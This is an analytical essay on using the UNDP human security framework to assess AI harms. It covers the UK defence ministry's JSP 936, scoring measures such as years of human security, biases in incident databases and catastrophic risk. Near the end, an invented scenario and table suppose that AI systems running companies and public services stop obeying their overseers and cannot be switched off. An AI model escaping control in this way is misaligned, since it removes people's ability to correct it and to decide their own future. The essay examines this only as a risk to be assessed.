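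An assessor can avoid the same mistake by giving each event one reference number and listing the losses under it. Each entry should name who lost what, and no loss should appear in two areas. If College Park had ten such photographs in a year and each led to three entries, the town would have had ten incidents, not thirty. Counting victims would require a separate list of people, so that the mayor counted once even if she had been harassed and had also lost an election.

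Merging the three entries into one would be just as wrong. If the website deleted the photograph, the mayor would probably receive less abuse. But a voter who had already seen it might still believe it until someone corrected it, and a woman who had decided not to stand for the council because of it would still not be on the ballot.

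## Who has already used human security to assess AI?

The clearest case is *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), published by the UK Ministry of Defence in November 2024. In it, the ministry told its staff to assess how any AI they develop or use affects people, and recommended using the factors of human security to do so. UNDP, which drew up the seven areas in 1994, has written about AI several times since, but mostly under the broader idea of human security or under human development.

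### From the people affected to a verdict

JSP 936 covers AI used in offices as well as in weapons. It applies to software that recognises objects in surveillance images, AI that suggests courses of action to commanders, and language models used in human resources. It excludes public search engines, predictive text on phones and ordinary office tools whose output carries little risk.

Paragraphs 52 to 55 deal with the effects on people. A development team must first identify everyone who interacts with its system or could be affected by it. The ministry gives its own personnel, civilians and the targets of military action as examples. If the software helps a drone pick out military vehicles on a road, that means the operators, the crews of enemy vehicles, and the people who live along the road or drive lorries on it.

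The team must then assess the effect on each group, make the effects as positive as possible, and justify any negative ones by showing that the benefits outweigh them. In doing so, it should consider the "seven factors associated with Human Security", among other things. An accuracy test might show that the software sometimes mistakes grain lorries for army lorries. Someone working through the factors would also notice that a town depends on those lorries for its bread.

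If the system has several modes or levels of autonomy, the team must assess all of them. The drone might suggest a target in one mode but track it without help in another, and the second mode leaves the operator less time to spot a mistake.

Finally, the ministry distinguishes harmful effects from intended military effects. If the drone helps to destroy a tank, the crew's deaths are an intended effect, but if the vehicle turns out to be a bus, the passengers' deaths are a harm. Even when the intended effect is lethal, the team should show that the benefit of using AI outweighs any wider negative impacts.

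The ministry uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that staff ought to apply as far as possible. Staff must identify the people affected and assess the impact on them, but using the human security factors is only recommended. A team could therefore comply without considering food, for example.

Concern for people is one of the ministry's five ethical principles for AI. An ethical risk assessment must address these principles and rate each use of AI from minor to critical. Senior officials in the relevant part of the ministry oversee lower-rated risks, while severe and critical risks go to one of its top civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Staff must halt a system if severe harms are occurring or there are catastrophic risks.

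So the ministry, unlike the frontier frameworks, puts small and catastrophic harms on the same scale. But the published directive doesn't specify how much hunger or how many injuries would make a risk "major". The rating also reflects the risk that would remain if the safeguards worked as intended, so a team that is too confident in its safeguards will get a rating that is too low.

### Seven factors that became eight

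JSP 936 refers to seven human security factors but lists eight. The extra factor, information, comes from the Ministry of Defence's general policy on human security, *Human Security in Defence* (JSP 985, 2024), which refers to "seven plus one" factors.

The ministry added information as an area so that military planners would consider false and malicious information and its effects on people. Its definition also covers people who cannot get information they need, and the disruption when a society suddenly loses access to its data. The addition is useful for AI because an assessor could put an influence campaign under information without having to show that it amounts to repression.

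The new factor is less useful for filling the other gaps in the 1994 list. Its definition does not mention privacy. It comes closer to covering autonomy, because it mentions that people can use information to manipulate or control others, but it would still not cover the care home residents.

JSP 936 also shortens the original seven to one line each, and most of them lose something.

| Area | UNDP in 1994 | Ministry of Defence in JSP 936 |
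|---|---|---|
| Personal | Safety from physical violence, including violence by states | Minimise unnecessary physical harm |
| Political | A society that honours basic human rights | Uphold the UK's democratic values, including freedom of expression |
| Economic | An assured basic income | Maintain quality of life, or improve it where possible |
| Community | The safety of belonging to a group, without discrimination or ethnic violence | Maintain traditional relationships with cultural heritage |
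| Health | Not clearly defined; covers disease and unequal access to care | Prevent illness through a healthy lifestyle |
| Food | Physical and economic access to basic food | Maintain physical and economic access to food that meets dietary needs |
| Environmental | Safety from damage to the surroundings people depend on | Minimise the impact on the environment, with fair access to resources or industrialisation |
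| Information | Not a separate area | Give people information that empowers them without manipulating them |

The ministry's summary keeps almost all of the UNDP's definition of food security. Health loses the most, because the summary's reference to unhealthy lifestyles doesn't cover people whose local hospital has lost its electricity. The economic summary sets no minimum, so a system would pass if it left a destitute family as poor as before. The community summary keeps heritage but omits ethnic violence. It therefore wouldn't clearly cover the harm from software that wrongly marked men of one ethnic group as fighters, although staff must check for bias under another of the five principles.

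The environmental summary in JSP 936 seems to contain a copying error. It describes industrialisation as something people should have fair access to, whereas the ministry's JSP 985 lists it among the things that could make conflict more likely.

JSP 936 refers readers to JSP 985, which has fuller definitions that include ethnic violence, clean water and health services. An assessor who relied only on the short list could complete every entry and still miss much of what UNDP intended.

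### When the person affected is the target

The defence ministry includes the targets of military action among the people whose security its staff must consider. This fits UNDP's view that human security is universal, which would cover enemy soldiers. But because the ministry distinguishes harmful effects from intended ones, it excludes the worst thing likely to happen to those soldiers, which is being killed deliberately. UNDP counted war waged by another state as a threat to personal security, whether or not that state intended the deaths, whereas the ministry asks its staff to minimise only "unnecessary" physical harm.

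It has good reasons for keeping the two kinds of effect apart. The law of armed conflict allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants, so no weapon could pass if every such death counted against it. The separation also makes it harder to use a mission's success to hide civilian deaths. Targets still have some protection, because soldiers may not attack someone who has surrendered. Software that cannot recognise a white flag would therefore cause unnecessary harm.

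The weakness is that whoever plans the mission decides which effects are intended, and the four paragraphs do not require an assessor to judge whether those effects are worth causing. Elsewhere in the document, the Ministry of Defence says that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. It accepts that some ideas might be impossible to carry out ethically, but considers it much more likely that a team can find an acceptable way. Such an assessment can improve how an army uses AI, but it will rarely lead the army to give up a project because of its purpose.

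### Use in practice

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is the best public evidence of how the ministry applies JSP 936. It describes the work as being at a "formative stage". Seventeen organisations, ranging from the Army to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters, had each appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and the ministry had developed a toolkit for assessing ethical risks. In their statements, all the officers named a shortage of qualified staff as the main challenge. A few organisations were not yet using AI.

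The report never mentions the human security factors and contains no completed assessment. The ministry says the report covers how well the organisations are adopting responsible practices, not the wider impacts of AI, which explains the omission. Still, outsiders cannot tell whether any team has changed a system because of what it found when it assessed effects on food or health. The ministry has to keep some details of its weapons secret, but it could publish an assessment of a language model used in human resources without helping an enemy.

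A set of public ethics cards gives a better idea of what an assessor might write. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory helped produce them to prompt discussion, and they do not replace the compulsory risk assessment. The card *What does it mean to assess and consider Human Centricity* covers the factors. It, too, lists seven, then adds information as an eighth.

The card's best suggestion, under personal security, is that working with a system for a long time may affect its operator in ways that could make domestic violence more likely. Testing the software would not reveal this, and the victim would not appear on a list of users or targets. The card also extends personal security to psychological harm, damage to reputation and the handling of personal data, so it covers privacy, which the information factor does not.

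Other entries would be less useful to the drone team. The food entry is largely about food banks, imports and rising prices in Britain, and has little on farmers in a country where British forces are fighting. Under political security, developers are to consider which rights a government may limit in a national emergency. That is a valid legal question, but it is more about the government's powers than about what people need from the state.

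### UNDP keeps the idea and sets the list aside

UNDP's *New threats to human security in the Anthropocene* (2022) has a chapter on digital technology that covers, in turn, cyberattacks and the side effects of new technology, social media, decisions made by AI, and unequal access to innovation. The chapter is not organised by the seven areas, which appear in an annex on the history of human security. There, UNDP calls them "overlapping and incomplete" but credits them with getting the concept across to governments.

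The section on AI covers many everyday harms. Ride-hailing drivers worked 65 hours a week on average, and many felt unable to refuse a job because an algorithm might lower their rating and give them less work. Systems that diagnose eye disease had been trained almost entirely on data from patients in China, Europe and North America, so they might not work well for people elsewhere. A recruitment platform gave programmers credit for visiting a Japanese comics site that women tended to avoid. At least 64 governments were using facial recognition for surveillance.

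These examples would be easy to sort into the seven areas. The drivers belong under economic security, the eye patients under health, the women programmers under economic and community security, and surveillance of protesters under political security. Wrongful charges based on facial recognition, which UNDP also discusses, would go under personal security.

For the remaining two areas, food and the environment, the section mentions only benefits, such as better weather forecasts for small farmers and help with running electricity grids. UNDP criticised the electricity use and electronic waste of cryptocurrencies a few pages earlier, but not those of AI. The omission was understandable in early 2022, before the boom in data centres. Still, if UNDP had quickly checked the section against its own list of seven areas, it would have noticed that it had found no harms in two of them, and looked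 for some.

UNDP argued that governments were tackling climate change, conflict, pandemics and data protection separately when these problems make one another worse. It proposed adding solidarity to protection and empowerment, and built an experimental index of how insecure people feel. It had a reason for not using the seven areas as headings, since they could have encouraged the separation it was criticising. But it could have written the chapter around the links between threats and then used the seven areas to see what was missing.

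For the concept's thirtieth anniversary, UNDP's report office held a colloquium at the UN headquarters, "Human Security at 30: New Horizons in the AI Age". More than 300 people took part in person or online, according to UNDP's *HDRO colloquium explores “Human Security and AI for Human Development”*. The philosopher Toby Ord spoke about existential risk, and Rita Singh, a scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, replied that people were the danger and AI was "not a tool to fear". A closed afternoon session dealt with measurement and may have covered assessment methods, but UNDP's account does not describe what the participants proposed.

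The discussions fed into UNDP's 2025 *Human Development Report*, *A matter of choice* (2025). It mainly argues that AI's effects will depend on the choices people make about its design and use. IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI’s Potential to Reignite Development* lists the report's three areas for action: an economy in which people work with AI instead of competing against it, innovation that keeps people in control from design to use, and investment in education and health. These policies belong more to human development than to human security, because they aim mainly to widen people's choices, not to make those choices dependable.

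UNDP names all seven areas once in its October 2025 note on digital technology, in a sentence crediting open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and change, with supporting security in every area. The examples that follow include web servers, medical records for more than 22 million patients, and weather data, but none concerns discrimination or repression. UNDP therefore uses the list to show how widely people benefit, not to check for harm. IEAI's *AI for Human Security* (2024) is likewise about what AI tools can do for people who work on human security.

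The note usefully describes harm by group, covering poor communities that face biased lending systems, migrants under surveillance, women harassed online and older people targeted by scams. This resembles the first step in JSP 936, but the British ministry also recommends going through the factors for each group, which UNDP did not do.

### For the people or for the mission

The ministry calls human security the right thing to do, but also a "force multiplier" that helps the armed forces "plan, fight and win". In *The Logic of Human Security and Why it Matters*, a Wavell Room commentary, Toby Fenton writes that Britain was the first country to make human security part of its military policy, in 2019, and that the practical results are hard to assess. He argues that the concept's real purpose was to solve the problem of war by understanding how feeling insecure changes individuals' behaviour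 and may lead to violence. He therefore argues that armed forces should give more weight to the insecurities most likely to cause conflict.

The 1994 report gives Fenton some support, since UNDP hoped that early action on poverty and repression would prevent wars. But it also counted hunger and disease as threats whether or not the victims were likely to take up arms. Under Fenton's rule, a peaceful, starving village could rank below a well-fed town close to revolt. That is a poor way to decide whose losses count in an assessment of AI, though it may be a sensible way to deploy soldiers.

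The list can still be useful when the motives behind it are military. If commanders spare a clinic because bombing it would turn the local population against them, the patients are as safe as if the commanders had acted from kindness. But some harms don't set back the mission, for example because the victims have no influence or nobody learns what happened to them. Those victims get little protection from a recommendation that staff may set aside, in an assessment that the public never sees.

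A civilian ministry could use much of the same procedure. A welfare office that uses AI to judge disability claims could identify the claimants, their families and its own staff, go through the areas for each group, and repeat the exercise if it later let the system refuse claims without an official's approval. It should be much more careful with the exemption for intended effects. If the office aims to cut spending, it could describe every refusal as intended, and the assessment would then leave out harms such as a claimant being unable to pay her rent.

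## Can the seven areas rank risks, or only list them?

An official who has gone through all seven areas still has to decide which problem to deal with first. Suppose a welfare office finds that its AI system leaves some claimants short of rent, delays medical help for others and uses a lot of electricity, and can afford to fix only one of these problems. The 1994 list does not help the office choose, because UNDP set no minimum size for a threat and no scale for comparing threats in different areas.

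### Too vague to set priorities

Scholars of international security raised this problem within a decade. Roland Paris (2001), in *Human Security: Paradigm Shift or Hot Air?*, called the term "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness". He thought it gave little guidance to policymakers who had to choose between competing goals, and proposed keeping it only as a name for a broad field of research. Yuen Foong Khong (2001), in *Human security: A shotgun approach to alleviating human misery?*, warned that treating the individual as a matter of security could create false priorities, false hopes and false assumptions about causes.

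False priorities are the most serious of these for anyone assessing AI. To call something a security threat is to claim it should come before other things. If a stolen pension, a polluted neighbourhood and a dying language are all called security threats, the label gives none of them priority over the others.

The political scientist Andrew Mack, who wrote the feasibility study for the *Human Security Report*, had the same doubt from a researcher's point of view. The report surveys violence around the world and uses the narrow definition. Its introduction accepts that a concept covering both genocide and affronts to personal dignity may help campaigners, but says it has "limited utility for policy analysis". Part of the reasoning was that anyone who wants to know whether poverty causes violence has to measure the two separately, which is impossible if the definition of insecurity already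 includes both.

Mack's problem is the easiest to solve, because an assessor can keep seven separate entries without adding them up. The objection from Paris and Khong is harder to answer. Even Edward Newman, who wants to rescue the concept, concedes in *Human Security: Reconciling Critical Aspirations with Political ‘Realities’* (2016) that the broad version gives up analytical precision for moral persuasion. But the objection from Paris and Khong would be decisive only if nobody could add a threshold or a scale to the list, and several people have tried.

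### A threshold of severity

One answer is to use the Commission on Human Security's idea of a vital core, under which a threat counts only if it is severe and widespread. That rules out the camera at a Scottish football match that followed a bald head instead of the ball. The test is harder to apply to Angela Lipps, who spent more than five months in jail after a false facial recognition match, because her loss was severe but nobody knows how widespread such cases are.

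*The Idea of Human Security* (Gasper, 2010) applies the same idea within each area. Gasper argues that human security covers only those health problems that leave people below a minimum their society considers acceptable. He thinks Khong and his co-author Neil MacFarlane missed this when they limited human security to organised violence, because they believed nothing could have priority unless they excluded whole areas such as health.

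Taylor Owen made the threshold part of the definition in an article in UNIDIR's *Human rights, human security and disarmament* (2004). He proposed selecting threats by severity, regardless of cause, since a death from a flood is no different from a death from a gun. Under his definition, human security means protecting the vital core from "critical and pervasive" threats in six areas. He dropped community security because he did not think the integrity of a culture, however important, belonged in the core.

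Only threats that take lives or seriously endanger them meet the threshold, and Owen accepted that most suppression of religious freedom would not. Fatal advice from a chatbot would qualify if it were common enough. A graduate's failure to get a job offer and a fake nude photograph probably would not, and there is no area for the slow loss of a language.

Unlike the catastrophe thresholds, Owen's threshold depends on what happens to each person and how common it is, so sixty separate deaths from a chatbot's advice could meet it.

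Owen had also described a paradox in *Measuring Human Security* (2003): the more harms a definition includes, the harder it is to measure. Researchers usually get round this by listing the threats they think matter, which brings in their own biases, or by using whatever data exist, which favours threats that large institutions already count. Owen instead chose threats region by region. For Cambodia he chose thirteen, including landmines, floods, HIV/AIDS and domestic violence, and mapped local data on them. The maps showed where several threats overlapped. They also showed strong correlations, for example between how heavily an area had been bombed and how poor it was.

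Such a map helps an aid agency decide where to work, but not whether to clear mines or build flood defences there, because a threshold only separates the threats that count from those that don't. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who tried out these approaches with her students, wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that thresholds narrow the list but will always be contested. She left open how an analyst should weigh the likelihood of a harm, its gravity and the number of people it reaches.

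### Years above a minimum

Gary King and Christopher Murray (2002), in *Rethinking Human Security*, put all three into one number. Their measure resembles life expectancy, but it counts only the future years that a person can expect to spend above a minimum in every important domain of life. Anyone below the minimum in even one domain is in what they call "generalized poverty". In slightly simplified notation, the measure for one person is:

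YIHS = ∫₀^∞ [1 − P(t)] × S(t) × δᵗ dt

- YIHS stands for years of individual human security.
- t is the time from now, in years.
- S(t) is the probability that the person is still alive at time t.
- P(t) is the probability that, if alive at time t, the person is below the minimum in at least one domain.
- δ is the discount factor. If it is 1, a year in the distant future counts as much as next year, and if it is less than 1, later years count for less.
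- The integral adds up all the moments from now on.

Without discounting, a woman who is certain to live another 40 years and has a 10% chance of being below the minimum at any time has 36 years of human security. If an unreliable benefits system raises that chance to 15%, she loses two of those years, leaving 34. A shorter life would also reduce the total by lowering S(t). For a whole population, King and Murray average the totals of everyone now alive.

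They suggested five domains and a minimum for four of them. The minimum income was $365 a year, in 1985 dollars adjusted for local prices. The minimum for health was 0.25 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). For education it was five or six years of schooling, and for democracy it was the right to vote in at least one free and fair election. The fifth domain, political freedom, had no ready minimum because almost all of the more than 800 existing measures of freedom and democracy assessed governments rather than the position of individual citizens.

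Anyone who averages income and health into an index has to decide how many dollars make up for a given amount of illness. King and Murray avoid this decision because they treat one shortfall as enough, so a person is either above all the minimums or not. Their rule still requires value judgements, because somebody has to choose where to set each minimum.

Most everyday AI harm in rich countries would not count under the minimums King and Murray chose. An American graduate who works in a shop because no software company will hire her earns far more than the income minimum of $365 a year. Severe depression scores 0.6 on the health scale, well above the minimum, so the harm from a chatbot that made a user severely depressed would count only if it also shortened the user's life. King and Murray set the minimums this low so that nobody could deny that people below them were in poverty, which was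 sensible for comparing countries in 2002. An assessor of AI would need higher minimums, such as a national poverty line or enough money to keep one's home.

The domains do not match the seven areas either. Education is not on UNDP's list, while food, the environment, personal safety and community have no domain of their own and count only through their effects on the other domains or on length of life. Because the framework can take any number of domains, an assessor could set a minimum for each of the seven areas. However, Homolar finds in *Human security benchmarks* that no single global benchmark exists and that the main indices give a narrow picture of a secure life.

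### A common harm and an unlikely disaster

Even so, the measure can compare two risks that frontier frameworks and harm taxonomies usually treat separately. In an example with invented numbers, an AI system used by employers and welfare offices pushes 1% of a population of one million below the minimum for two years. That is 10,000 people and 20,000 lost person-years.

The same population also faces a 0.1% chance this year of an AI-assisted disaster that would kill 20% of it. Each of the 200,000 victims would lose 40 years above the minimum, for a total of eight million person-years. Multiplied by the probability, the expected loss is 8,000 person-years. The everyday harm kills no one, but it ranks first because its expected loss is two and a half times as large.

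The order depends on the probability of the disaster:

| Chance of disaster this year | Expected loss (person-years) | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 800 | Everyday harm |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | Everyday harm |
| 0.25% | 20,000 | Equal |
| 1% | 80,000 | Disaster |

The order also depends on the period assessed and where the minimum is set. If the everyday harm happens once but the 0.1% danger returns every year, the disaster overtakes it in the third year, when its cumulative expected losses reach about 24,000 person-years. If the assessor used a lower minimum, such as King and Murray's income line, and only 500 of the 10,000 people fell below it, the everyday harm would shrink to 1,000 person-years and rank second, even though no one would be better off.

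Discounting favours the everyday harm. At 3% a year, which King and Murray describe as the upper end of current practice in health economics, a victim's 40 lost years count as about 23. The disaster would then need a probability of about 0.4% to match the everyday harm. King and Murray prefer to count distant years as equal to near ones, or almost equal.

The calculation also counts only the dead. Gasper stresses that societies, like people, can pass a point beyond which they collapse. If the disaster left the 800,000 survivors below the minimum for five years, that would add another four million person-years to the loss, and the break-even probability would fall from 0.25% to about 0.17%. The measure leaves out people not yet born.

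The comparison is still useful. An official who ranked risks by number of deaths would put the disaster first however unlikely it was, and one who ranked them by number of people affected this year would probably put the everyday harm first. To use the measure, both would have to state a probability, a duration and a minimum, and other people could then dispute each of these.

### What the total hides

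The disaster's probability is the least reliable number in the example. King and Murray wanted to estimate risks from long historical records, which exist for floods and civil wars but not for AI disasters. If half the experts consulted put the chance at 0.01% and the other half at 1%, the average is about 0.5%, which gives an expected loss of about 40,000 person-years and ranks the disaster first. But half of the experts think it is by far the smaller risk, and a reader who saw only the total would not know they disagreed. It would be more honest to report a range of 800 to 80,000 person-years, even though the range doesn't settle which risk ranks first.

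Real estimates vary in ways that make ranking at least as hard. The experts in MIT's survey gave most types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, or about 2% a year, which is eight times the break-even point in the example. But a catastrophic outcome may be far less severe than the death of a fifth of the population, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

A more troubling flaw is that the measure counts people only once even if they are below the minimum in several domains. If 10,000 people lose their income because of an AI system and a different 10,000 lose their health, each for two years, the loss is 40,000 person-years. If the same 10,000 people lose both, the loss is only 20,000, although they are surely worse off than people who lose one. To distinguish these cases, researchers need data on income, health and freedom for the same individuals,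 but most statistics cover one subject at a time.

The consequences for the very poor are worse. On this measure, a refugee already below the income minimum loses nothing if police jail him after a false facial recognition match. If he were certain to stay below the minimum for the rest of his life, even his death would leave the total unchanged, because the formula gives those years a value of zero. King and Murray did not intend this, since they designed the measure to direct help to people in the most dire situations. The measure does reward lifting people above the minimum, but an official could do that most cheaply by choosing those just below it.

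An assessor can fix some of this by reporting deaths separately and recording how many minimums each person has fallen below. That means giving up the single number, which was the main attraction, but the change is worth making because the original ranking gives no weight to some people's deaths.

The measure also leaves out fear, because King and Murray deliberately based it on estimated risks rather than on how safe people feel. They give the example of car workers in Detroit who feel insecure because they might lose their jobs, even though unemployment would leave them far above the global poverty line. They also define a version for perceived security, using each person's own minimums and guesses about the future, but consider it less relevant to policy. A measure based on estimated risks misses much of the effect of AI-generated hate material, which can frighten people without putting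 them in greater physical danger.

### How insecure people feel

In its 2022 report, UNDP tried to measure fear directly with the Index of Perceived Human Insecurity. It built the index from the World Values Survey, in which interviewers ask people in many countries the same questions. UNDP grouped the answers into dimensions and subdimensions of insecurity. The questions cover worries about violence and making a living, so the index is broad in the same way as the 1994 list.

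UNDP estimated that six in seven people worldwide felt insecure in the years before the Covid-19 pandemic. People in poorer countries tended to feel less secure, but even in countries with the highest human development, fewer than a quarter of people felt secure. Insecurity was rising in most countries with data and surged in some of the richest. UNDP also found that people who felt more secure tended to trust others more, whether or not they were satisfied with their finances.

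These results are a good argument against judging security by average income and life expectancy, which were then at record levels, but they are a poor guide to priorities. An index that counts six out of seven people as insecure has much the same problem that Paris saw in the concept of human security, whereas King and Murray's minimums would count almost no one in a rich country as insecure. The data predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether AI has made anyone more afraid.

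Asking people what they fear can still correct an official's list. Gasper describes a national study in Latvia in which people's main worries included paying for major medical care and for old age, abuse at home, and abuse by officials such as the police. He considers these fears easy to understand but not to predict. A similar study in Bangladesh found that the police made poor people feel less secure. A ministry that bought facial recognition to make people safer would want to know this before using it.

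However, fear is an unreliable guide to the size of a danger. Gasper notes that people's fears usually correspond to something real, even when they misjudge the probabilities. That is a reason to record fear as a separate harm rather than use it to estimate other harms.

### Ranking harms by who suffers them

Nobody has the AI data that King and Murray's measure requires, so Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, tried to use much less. They argue that people can often agree that one harm is worse than another without agreeing how much worse. Their method therefore needs only a ranking of harms by severity.

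Vei and colleagues used 816 expert annotations of incidents collected by AIAAIC, the project behind one of the harm taxonomies. Each annotation gives a type of harm and the group that suffered it. They ranked nine groups by severity, from lowest to highest: artists and content creators, "subjects", businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government, and the general public. For each type of harm, they plotted severity against the cumulative share of annotations across the groups and used the area under the curve as the score.

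With nine groups, that area is simple to calculate without the curve:

score = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) ÷ 9

If half the annotations for a harm concern users (rank 6) and half concern the general public (rank 9), the average rank is 7.5 and the score is 0.78. Vei and colleagues also calculated the lowest and highest scores each harm could get if the nine groups were ranked in a different order.

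| Type of harm | Score | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.13–0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 0.13–0.86 |
| Psychological | 0.73 | 0.19–0.80 |
| Emotional and psychological | 0.70 | 0.18–0.81 |
| Societal and cultural | 0.70 | 0.24–0.76 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 0.21–0.78 |
| Reputational | 0.67 | 0.23–0.76 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.19–0.80 |
| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.35–0.67 |

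The order in which Vei and colleagues place the affected groups largely determines their ranking of harms, so the ranking does not support their conclusion that political and physical harms need the most urgent attention. Political and economic harms come first because they mostly affect government and the general public, which Vei and colleagues placed at the top. They say this order is only an illustration and users can choose their own. If a user reversed it, political and economic harms would come last, with a score of 0.15, and financial and business harms would come first, with 0.49.

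In one stability test, swapping neighbouring groups in the order up to five times hardly changed the ranking of harms. But a few such swaps leave most of the order intact, so the test shows only that small disagreements about the order don't matter. People who care about human security might disagree more widely. They could well put vulnerable groups above the government, and they would want to know why a harm to a worker should count for less than the same harm to an investor's customers.

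More seriously, the score leaves out the size of the loss and the number of people who suffer it. Five incidents that mildly annoyed the general public would score 0.94, while five hundred deaths among workers would score 0.5. Averaging the ranks also treats every step in the order as equally large, which is the assumption Vei and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Working from an order is still a good idea, and their framework lets users rank incidents or harms directly when they have no information about groups. An assessor using the seven areas could ask claimants and officials to rank actual losses by severity, from a late payment to a lost home to a death. The ranking could show that a system that has made people homeless should be fixed before one that delays their letters, though it would not produce a precise score.

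### Counts are not rates

Any ranking built on AI incident databases is also limited by the gaps in their data. To turn a count of reported cases into a rate of harm, a researcher would need to know how many cases went unreported and how many people used the system or were subject to it.

Suppose a database lists 50 incidents for a chatbot with 100 million users and 10 for a chatbot with one million. The smaller chatbot's reported rate is 20 times as high, at one incident per 100,000 users rather than one per two million, even though the larger one looks five times as harmful by raw count. If journalists also report one in ten incidents involving the larger chatbot, because it is famous, but only one in a hundred involving the smaller one, the true totals are 500 and 1,000. The smaller chatbot then has twice as many incidents, and its rate is 200 times as high.

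Severity ratings are no more reliable. Vei and colleagues cite research showing that editors of the AI Incident Database often rate the same incident differently because they have incomplete information. The OECD's incident monitor relies mostly on news articles and uses automated tools to identify who was harmed, an approach they consider unreliable for complex or little-reported cases. They chose AIAAIC's data because human experts had annotated it. Careful annotation improves the description of each recorded incident, but other incidents are still missing from the collection.

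Their test for missing data deleted up to 80% of the annotations at random, and the harms with the highest and lowest scores stayed the same. This doesn't show that the ranking would hold with real gaps, which aren't random. A fake picture of a mayor gets into the news, but a family that loses its food aid usually doesn't, so the missing cases are concentrated in particular areas and among particular people. If the number of recorded incidents doubles in a year, AI may have done twice as much harm, or twice as many reporters may have been looking for it.

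A single incident can still prove that a harm can happen, and several can suggest what to look for. To rank the harm, an assessor needs a random sample of everyone affected. If the welfare office drew 1,000 of its 20,000 decisions at random, had officials decide them again and found ten wrongful refusals, the estimated rate of wrongful refusals would be about 1%, with a margin of error from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. The office could then estimate that it had made between 100 and 360 wrongful refusals in all, including those of claimants who never complained.

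## Does a focus on people also cover catastrophic risks?

A welfare office can estimate its errors by sampling past decisions, but this method doesn't work for a catastrophe that has never happened. The seven areas could still help an assessor describe how such a catastrophe would affect people, so one framework might cover both a wrongly refused disability claim and a pandemic.

The argument for including catastrophic risks is that governments and international bodies owe security to people, and that a catastrophe would harm people in most or all of the seven areas. Catastrophes therefore belong in an assessment of human security, alongside everyday harms.

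This argument justifies including catastrophes. UNDP's definition covers sudden disruptions as well as chronic threats, and a chapter from the Global Governance Forum (2024) lists preventing war and dealing with pandemics and famines among the tasks of human security. But the argument does not show that a catastrophe is bad only because it harms people. That conclusion needs the stronger premise that only people are worth securing, which most of the objections dispute.

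At UNDP's colloquium on human security and AI, Toby Ord said that the countries that develop a powerful technology will probably capture an unequal share of its benefits. If it also poses an existential risk, one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, "this terrible downside is imposed equally on all people of the world". A farmer in Malawi may face the same chance of extinction as an AI company's shareholders in California, though she owns no shares and has no vote on the laws that govern the company. Someone assessing American national security has no particular reason to count the risk to her, but someone assessing human security does.

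Extinction would affect everyone equally, but smaller catastrophes would affect people less equally. In a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, the shareholders would probably get treatment first. UNDP, which was not a neutral host, reports that Ord and Rita Singh disagreed about AI but both supported human security as a tool for managing catastrophic risks.

### Three catastrophes in seven areas

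Three invented cases test the second premise. In the first, someone uses an AI model to design a contagious virus and releases it. In the second, an AI agent shuts down the power grids of several countries for weeks. In the third, AI systems that run companies and public services stop obeying the people in charge, who cannot switch them off.

| Area | Engineered pandemic | Attack on power grids | AI systems escape control |
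|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Workplaces close and wages stop | Payments fail and factories stand idle | AI systems control money and jobs |
| Food | Too few healthy people to harvest and deliver | Refrigeration fails and shops empty | Farms may lose land and energy |
| Health | Mass illness and full hospitals | Hospitals and waterworks lose power | Depends on what the systems do |
| Environmental | Little direct effect | Untreated sewage enters rivers | Pollution, if AI industry expands unchecked |
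| Personal | A deliberate attack on people's lives | Accidents, cold and looting | Violence, if people resist |
| Community | Families cannot meet, and people blame minorities | Isolated people get no help | Manipulation may divide groups |
| Political | Emergency rule and postponed elections | Curfews, and officials who cannot reach the public | Elections no longer decide what governments do |

The premise holds up well for the pandemic and the blackout. An assessor who knows how hospitals, farms and waterworks operate can fill in most of those two columns, and may notice effects that a specialist would miss. For example, a biosecurity team that counts infections could easily overlook a pandemic's effect on the harvest.

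The last column is much weaker because nearly every entry depends on what the AI systems would do, which nobody knows. Its main loss, control over the future, also has no area of its own. If the systems kept everyone fed, healthy and safe, only the political entry would show that anything had gone wrong. People everywhere would be in the same position as the care home residents who no longer run their own lives.

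The table also doesn't record how long a harm lasts. A closed workplace gets the same entry whether it reopens in a month or never. This matters little for most everyday harms, because people can usually repair them at least in part. It matters much more for catastrophic risks, because the end of a civilisation differs from a bad year mainly in being permanent.

The table also doesn't show which losses happen together. Suppose each of ten towns has a 1% chance of a blackout in any week, and the blackouts are unrelated. On average, one town loses power every ten weeks, and its neighbours can lend it generators. An attacker with a one-in-10,000 chance each week of cutting off all ten towns would add only 1% to the expected number of blackouts, but would account for almost all of the chance of a week in which no town can help another.

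Finally, the kinds of security on the 1994 list depend on someone being left to help. Economic security relies on a public safety net, and health security on clinics. After three weeks without electricity, a benefits office could not pay anyone, a pharmacy's insulin would have spoiled and the police could not take calls.

An assessor can keep the focus on people's security and also record how long each loss would last, what else would fail at the same time and which institutions would still work. UNDP's warning that threats spread from one area to the rest supports doing so. But the assessor would be relying mostly on these additions to recognise a catastrophe, and UNDP's list of seven areas includes none of them.

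### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would kill more than eight billion people and prevent the birth of everyone who would have come after them. The seven areas of human security cover the deaths but not the loss of future generations, because people who are never born have no daily lives to disrupt.

Sears (2020) argued in *Existential Security* that human security and national security both have serious limitations for dealing with man-made threats to civilisation and human survival. He proposed a separate framework for protecting humankind as a whole, including future generations.

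Part of this objection is easy to answer. A child born in 2050 will need food, health and safety like anyone else, and a virus that could still be circulating then threatens her security even though she does not exist yet. UNDP's preference for early prevention fits well with protecting her.

A focus on people is harder to extend to those who will never exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit famously compared a disaster that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. If only living people count, the second disaster is about 1% worse, because it kills some 80 million more. Anyone who thinks it is far worse than that must care about something besides the people killed.

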